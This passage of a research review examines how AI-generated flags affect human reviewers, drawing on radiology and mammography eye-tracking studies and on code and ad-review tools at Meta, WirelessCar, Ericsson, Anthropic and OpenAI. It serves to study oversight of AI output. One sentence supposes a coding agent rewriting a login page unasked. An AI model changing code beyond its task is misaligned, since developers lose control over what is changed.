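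Comparing the same cancers with and without the tool rules out the explanation that the unmarked ones were harder. But readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy cases with false marks, 39% instead of 21%. They may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, in which case neglect would account for only part of the fall. Their gaze on the unmarked cancers changed much less than their answers did, from 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second without the tool to 0.44 with it. Some readers may therefore have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

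Two other studies measured where radiologists looked. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which had a lesion. Boxes correctly marked 96 of these lesions, and the eye measurements cover only those 96. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, describes a study of 12 breast radiologists who read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer.

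| | Chest X-rays: effect of marks | Mammograms: without AI, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs | 11.1%, then 9.5% of the breast |
| Time to first look at the lesion | 1.3 seconds shorter | 3.4, then 3.8 seconds (not significant) |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 1.3 seconds longer | 4.4, then 5.4 seconds |
| Time per case | 4.9 seconds longer | 29.4, then 30.8 seconds (not significant) |

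In both studies, radiologists looked at the lesion for longer when they had marks. With marks, the chest radiologists covered more of the image, while the breast radiologists covered less. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the type of scan, but the order of the sessions could also explain the difference. The chest radiologists read with marks first, and the breast radiologists read without them first. Both groups covered less of the image in the later session, when they had already seen the same cases at least once, so neither study can separate the effect of marks from that of repetition.

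The boxes raised all three chest radiologists' accuracy on correctly marked lesions, by between 14 and 22 percentage points. On the 12 lesions in images without any box, the results differed sharply:

| Radiologist | Found without boxes in the session | Found with boxes in the session |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Second | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Third | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Together, the three radiologists went from 20 of 36 to 17 of 36, and the entire drop came from the second radiologist. That radiologist also read fastest in the session with boxes, with a median of about 5 seconds per correctly marked image, while the others took 13 and 15 seconds. A team that measures only the average effect of flags could miss a reviewer like this.

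### What carries over to long texts

People find more of what is correctly marked, but when marks are usually right, they find less of what isn't marked. This should carry over to long model outputs. Both laypeople searching for letters and experienced readers of mammograms found fewer unmarked targets. The rough estimates from the code-review experiment are consistent with this effect, while the experiment with planted errors in translations didn't settle the question. Reviewers who read the whole output should therefore not assume they will catch unflagged errors as often as they would without flags.

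It is much less certain how large the loss would be. Kunar's participants answered in little more than a second, whereas the breast radiologists took about half a minute per case. Laypeople may also lack the knowledge to overrule a mark, although expertise gives limited protection. Inside Precision Medicine describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice, supposedly from an AI, on how to classify mammograms. Experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the advice was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. The advice concerned the whole case, so it was closer to a pre-filled verdict than to a flag on a span.

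Text also has to be understood in order, whereas a radiologist can look at a marked place first and then search the rest of the image in any sequence. If the engineer starts at line 640 of the refund code, she may first have to find out where a variable got its value. This leads her through unflagged code, so she might neglect it less than a radiologist neglects unmarked tissue. But she also has much more reason to stop early, because the code takes hours to search and a mammogram takes seconds. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

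A lesion is usually visible in one place, so these experiments provide little evidence about cross-span errors. The nearest equivalent is an asymmetry, a patch of dense tissue in one breast that has no counterpart in the other. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists added about two asymmetries per 100 breasts after they saw the AI's findings. This suggests that software can draw attention to a relation between two places, but it doesn't show that radiologists compare unmarked places as carefully as before. The engineer's currency mismatch is harder to spot than an asymmetry because she has to understand both functions before she can see any conflict.

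The evidence for showing marks after a first reading is also only suggestive. It agrees with the advice to review code manually first, but it comes mainly from 20 laypeople, and part of the gain may reflect correct answers given for the wrong reason. The order also matters less as the flagger improves, since when the boxes were right, Kunar's participants did better seeing them from the start.

It should be tested whether people reviewing text also miss errors more often when errors are rare. If code reviewers behave like people searching images, they will miss a larger share of errors as models make fewer of them. Researchers could place the same planted bugs among mostly faulty programs or mostly sound ones, and compare how often reviewers find the bugs.

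## What tools in use and field studies show

In the experiments so far, researchers usually knew where at least some of the errors were. Companies that use flags in daily work have no list of known errors, so they count what they can observe, such as the comments programmers accept and the changes they later undo.

### Flags on code changes at Meta

In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe ARCTIC, Meta's system for reviewing code changes written by AI agents. They found that Meta's earlier AI reviewer rarely commented on what human reviewers cared about. Security made up 19.1% of the human comments but only 2.0% of the AI's, while coding conventions and documentation made up 7.2% of the human comments and 30.8% of the AI's. Sampling may explain part of this gap, because the human comments included only those that programmers had acted on, while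 the AI comments also included ones they had ignored.

A component called Spotlight produces ARCTIC's flags. A language model reads the change, its title and summary, and the contents of the modified files, and proposes regions that may need a reviewer's attention. In a second pass, it checks whether each proposal is correct, fits the purpose of the change, follows the software framework's rules, gives the programmer something to act on, and would satisfy a senior engineer. Spotlight drops any proposal that fails any check, sorts the rest by severity, and shows the top few with reasons.

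In the refund program, Spotlight might flag the misplaced decimal point in the tax rate. It has nowhere obvious to put a flag for the missing manager approval. ARCTIC has a separate check that could catch this omission, because it compares the whole change with what the developer wanted:

1. A model reads the developer's conversation with the coding agent, any plans, and linked documents such as the task description. It lists what the developer wanted, without seeing the code.
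2. An agent reads the code, without the conversation or the summary, and lists what the code does.
3. A model compares the two lists. It looks for requests that the code meets only partly or not at all, and for unrequested changes that add risk. It then gives the change an *intent drift* score from 0 (fully aligned) to 100.

For the refund program, manager approval for refunds above 500 euros would be in the list of requests but not in the list of what the code does. Reviewers would then search for one particular item, which also worked better for the clinical notes than asking "Is anything missing?" The check could also reveal that the agent had rewritten the login page without being asked, even if every line of the new page was correct.

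The currency mismatch would probably go unnoticed. An accurate summary of the code would be that it stores a refund amount and pays it out, which is what the shop asked for. The mismatch would show up only if the summary included the units.

The check also depends on a complete list of requests. On 121 changes, the more elaborate of two methods recovered 87.6% of the developers' intentions. The drift scores were least accurate in the middle of the scale. Human annotators placed 20 changes in the "moderate" band, where the code meets most requests but some only partly, and the model put only 7 of them there. A refund program that lacks only the approval step might well belong in this band. Across all bands, most of the model's mistakes were off by only one band.

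### How often Spotlight's flags hit a known issue

Maddila and colleagues compared Spotlight with the earlier AI reviewer on 208 changes that each had at least one known issue. Both tools used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Earlier reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Changes it flagged at all | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Changes where one of its top five flags hit a known defect | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Recall | 3.3% | 9.7% |
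| Precision | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Seconds until the first result | 336 | 55 |

Spotlight did about three times as well as the earlier tool, but its top five flags caught a known defect in only about 20 of the 208 changes. An engineer who read only the flagged regions would miss about nine in ten of the known issues. In the worked example from the theory section, the flags needed a recall of 67% for reading only the flagged regions to beat reviewing the whole output.

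The benchmark also had 90 clean changes, and the combined scores imply that Spotlight flagged about 38% of them. The earlier tool flagged fewer, so part of Spotlight's advantage on the faulty changes comes from flagging more changes in general.

The "known defects" are comments that human reviewers wrote on real changes. Maddila and colleagues removed praise, questions, trivial remarks and anything a reader couldn't have worked out from the change alone. If Spotlight flags a real bug that no reviewer mentioned, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

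Suppose a change has ten defects and human reviewers commented on two. Spotlight flags four of the ten, including one of those two. Its recall on the benchmark would be 50% and its precision 25%, but the true figures are 40% and 100%. Measured precision is therefore probably too low, while measured recall could be too high or too low because it ignores the bugs reviewers missed. Removing comments that required outside knowledge also excludes cross-span errors where one span is in code the change didn't touch.

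### When authors could skip prior review

In spring 2026, Meta let engineering teams opt in to a procedure where an author could declare a change correct and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first, provided that intent drift was low and Spotlight flagged no region. Authors declared 37% of eligible changes correct, and merged 76% of those without waiting for a review.

Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes since the launch, but programmers undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this rate acceptable for an early version.

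The absence of defects doesn't show that the procedure is safe, because someone has to notice a defect and trace it to a particular change, which can take months. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many changes authors reviewed themselves, which Maddila and colleagues don't report. If there were 900, the rule of three from the theory section would put the upper limit on the defect rate at about 0.33%. Without a defect rate for standard changes, it's impossible to say whether that would be good or bad.

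The doubled revert rate doesn't show that the procedure is harmful either. With 900 changes, 0.33% is three reverts, compared with about 1.5 expected at the standard rate. Three or more would happen by chance about one time in five. At the same rates, 9,000 changes would lead to about 30 reverts instead of 15, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance.

Even then, the cause would be unclear. The eligible changes had low drift and no flags, so they should have been safer than average. But the teams that volunteered may work faster or take more risks, and authors may revert a change for reasons other than a bug. Prior review also lets a colleague stop a bad change before it is merged, so that it never needs a revert.

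Another system at Meta had the opposite result. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which merges a change automatically if it passes eligibility rules, a risk score, a language model's review and further automatic checks. Programmers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these rates would be lower even if the language model's review had no effect.

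Meta could settle the question by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for self-review to a colleague first. Detecting a difference between 0.17% and 0.33% with 80% power would take about 15,000 changes in each half.

Meta also looked at whether seeing the drift score led authors to improve their changes. Across 193 pairs of successive versions, authors who saw the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. However, the authors who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, and the result is only borderline significant in a two-sided test. Authors who see a score may also learn to lower it without removing bugs.

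### Reviewers of product video ads

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues studied flags on 15-second video ads that AI generates from a shop's product pages. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), they describe ads in which a suitcase had its wheels in the wrong place and a narrator called it "unbreakable", a claim that wasn't in the listing.

Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads containing 562 scenes. AI flaggers, which Agarwaal and colleagues call judges, had already marked suspected problems with the product, the script and other aspects. Reviewers had to accept or reject each flag and could add problems they found themselves. Accepting a flag copied it into the review, so the review was pre-filled.

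The product flagger marked 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer said the product was wrong. But it marked 70% of all scenes, so random flags at the same rate would have covered 70% of the faulty ones. The gain over chance is 21 percentage points, or a factor of 1.3. Reviewers who watched only the flagged scenes would have skipped 30% of all scenes and missed 9% of the faulty ones.

Even the gain of 21 points may be too high, because reviewers created many of their marks by accepting flags. A fairer test used 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before any flagger existed. The flagger marked 56 of these scenes and caught 26 of the 29 faulty ones, a recall of 90% and a precision of 46%. Marking 56 scenes at random would have caught 13 or 14. The flagger's figures may also be somewhat too high, because Agarwaal and colleagues used the same labels to choose its design and left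 out 26 scenes on which the labellers were split.

#### The same ads without flags

Two people later reviewed 60 of the 120 ads with all flags hidden. One had never seen the ads, and the other had reviewed them with flags two weeks earlier.

| | With flags | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the product marked wrong: majority with flags, average of two reviewers without | 58% | 26% |
| Scenes with the product marked wrong: same reviewer both times | 57% | 19% |
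| Minutes per review (median), all reviewers | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Minutes per review (median), same reviewer both times | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Reviewers marked far more scenes when they could see flags, but their reviews also took longer. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the extra marks. In reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes with the flags hidden, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, while a majority of reviewers who saw the flags marked 65% of scenes in the same ads.

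Either the flags helped reviewers see real faults or reviewers accepted flags that were wrong. As a rough check, the flagger marked 90% of the faulty scenes and 33% of the sound ones among the labelled scenes. If those rates held for the 120 ads, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of their scenes were faulty. Reviewers with flags would then have been roughly right, and those without would have missed more than half of the faulty scenes.

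But if 24% of scenes were faulty, as in the labelled set, the flagger would have marked about 64% of the sound scenes, and the reviewers without flags, who marked 26%, would have been close to the true rate. Nobody labelled the 120 ads independently of the flags before the reviews began, so we can't use the data to distinguish between these explanations. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the added marks are correct.

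Flags may also help reviewers keep their concentration. The reviewer who saw the ads both ways saw them first with flags, and marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 50% in the next 20 and 59% in the last 20. With flags hidden, the same reviewer marked 25%, 21% and 12%. However, seeing the ads again could have bored this reviewer, and the other reviewer without flags showed no such decline.

Reviewers who had flags on other questions may have neglected caption placement, for which nobody had flags. They spent a median of 7 seconds on it, while the newcomer, who had no flags at all, spent 30 seconds. These were different people, so the gap may have nothing to do with the flags.

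Reviewers reported a script problem in 88 reviews. In 60 of those, the flagger had found nothing wrong, so the problem would have gone unrecorded if the form had skipped the script question in such cases. The form therefore asks every question, including those about unflagged parts.

The ads also had cross-span errors, such as a closing scene that repeats the opening one. A flagger that checks one scene at a time can't detect repetition, so one of the models processes all the scenes in order. In an earlier round, repeated scenes accounted for 57 of the 66 flags on scene quality that reviewers accepted. But repetition is easier to spot than a mismatch between units.

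### What programmers say about flags

At the Swedish software company WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) watched ten employees, most of them software engineers, review two real pull requests each. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* reports that the AI assistant gave participants a review at the start of one pull request and only answered their questions during the other. The researchers added the question-only version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that comments narrowed reviewers' search.

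Most participants preferred getting the review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. One worried about being influenced by the AI's suggestions: "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". The same person proposed getting a summary, looking for problems alone, and then asking the assistant whether there were others. This is close to the order Tufano and colleagues recommend.

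Participants also complained that long reviews made it hard to tell important findings from minor ones. In an earlier interview, one engineer said that false alarms make people stop reading automated comments and then miss real problems, which would lower d_f.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't count the bugs that participants found, so the preference for an early review doesn't show that it works better. Participants may prefer it because it helps them understand the change. They also liked that the assistant could look up the original task description, which one participant always opens first. Having that description could help a reviewer notice the refund program's missing approval without any flag.

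Programmers at Ericsson had a more mixed experience. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked nine experienced developers to use a review tool in their normal work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it was factually incorrect. Only two developers used the tool regularly, and two tried it just once.

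The tool used models from the Llama 2 generation, so these complaints may no longer apply. But it gave the model only the changed lines and the method around them, so even a better model could not have compared the two files to find the mismatch between cents and euros.

In a design study, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues asked programmers what they would want instead. The 17 participants voted on which problems with AI-written code were dangerous, and 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. In a later workshop, seven of them sketched tools. One tool would divide a change into the smallest groups of edits that have to go together for the program to compile and pass its tests. A group can include lines from several files, so it might show the engineer both halves of the currency mismatch at once.

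In another sketch, an AI marks areas of the code with red, yellow or green lights, where green means the code is probably correct. Many people who commented on the prototype wanted these lights on each group of edits too. The mammogram experiments give some reason for caution, because an explicit all-clear may discourage people from searching.

In one survey, 43 practitioners watched an animated demonstration of a proposed tool but did not use it. Of these, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort and 52% expected it to make judging trustworthiness easier. These expectations can't replace measured review times, since even developers given a complete list of planted issues reviewed no faster in an experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

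### What AI laboratories report about their own code reviews

AI companies now use automated reviewers on much of their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check them to remove false alarms and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes. The tool found issues in 84% of Anthropic's pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, close to the eight flags in the refund example. It found issues in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

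InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. People still decide whether to approve each pull request. If the tool's own comments count toward the 54%, the rise doesn't show whether human reviewers became more thorough.

According to Anthropic, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because an engineer can ignore a false finding without marking it. If Anthropic's engineers rated only 2.5% of findings, as the users of OpenAIReview did, marking 1% of all findings as incorrect would mean that 40% of their ratings were "incorrect".

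*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's automated reviewer as a way to check more code than people can oversee. According to ZenML's summary of their account, developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the model reviews every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

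A changed line is better evidence than a positive reaction, but it doesn't show that the comment prevented a defect. Suppose a tool makes 100 comments and authors change their code after 53 of them. If 20 of those changes fix a real bug, and tests or human reviewers would have caught 12 of the 20 anyway, the tool has prevented 8 defects. The other 33 changes might make the code tidier, do nothing useful or introduce new bugs. None of the laboratories' figures separates these cases.

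*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) explains how a comment can seem settled while the bug remains. A reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although quantities must be positive. The programmer blocks negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later edit fixes that, and then a change to another function lets zero back in. The comment may remain marked as resolved throughout.

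Alenezi tested this on artificial histories of small programs with 441 such concerns. One simple rule treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. It wrongly counted as fixed 72.9% of the program versions that still had the problem. Results with real programmers may be much better or worse, but the test shows why a count of resolved comments can't be used as a count of repaired bugs. A team could get a more accurate count by writing a test for each accepted comment and rerunning it whenever related code changes.

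Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely too much on the automated reviewer. The fall in human comments that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects might be a sign of this. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI and 46% for those made without it, although people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests made without AI. But automated reviewers may simply be making some of the comments people used to make.
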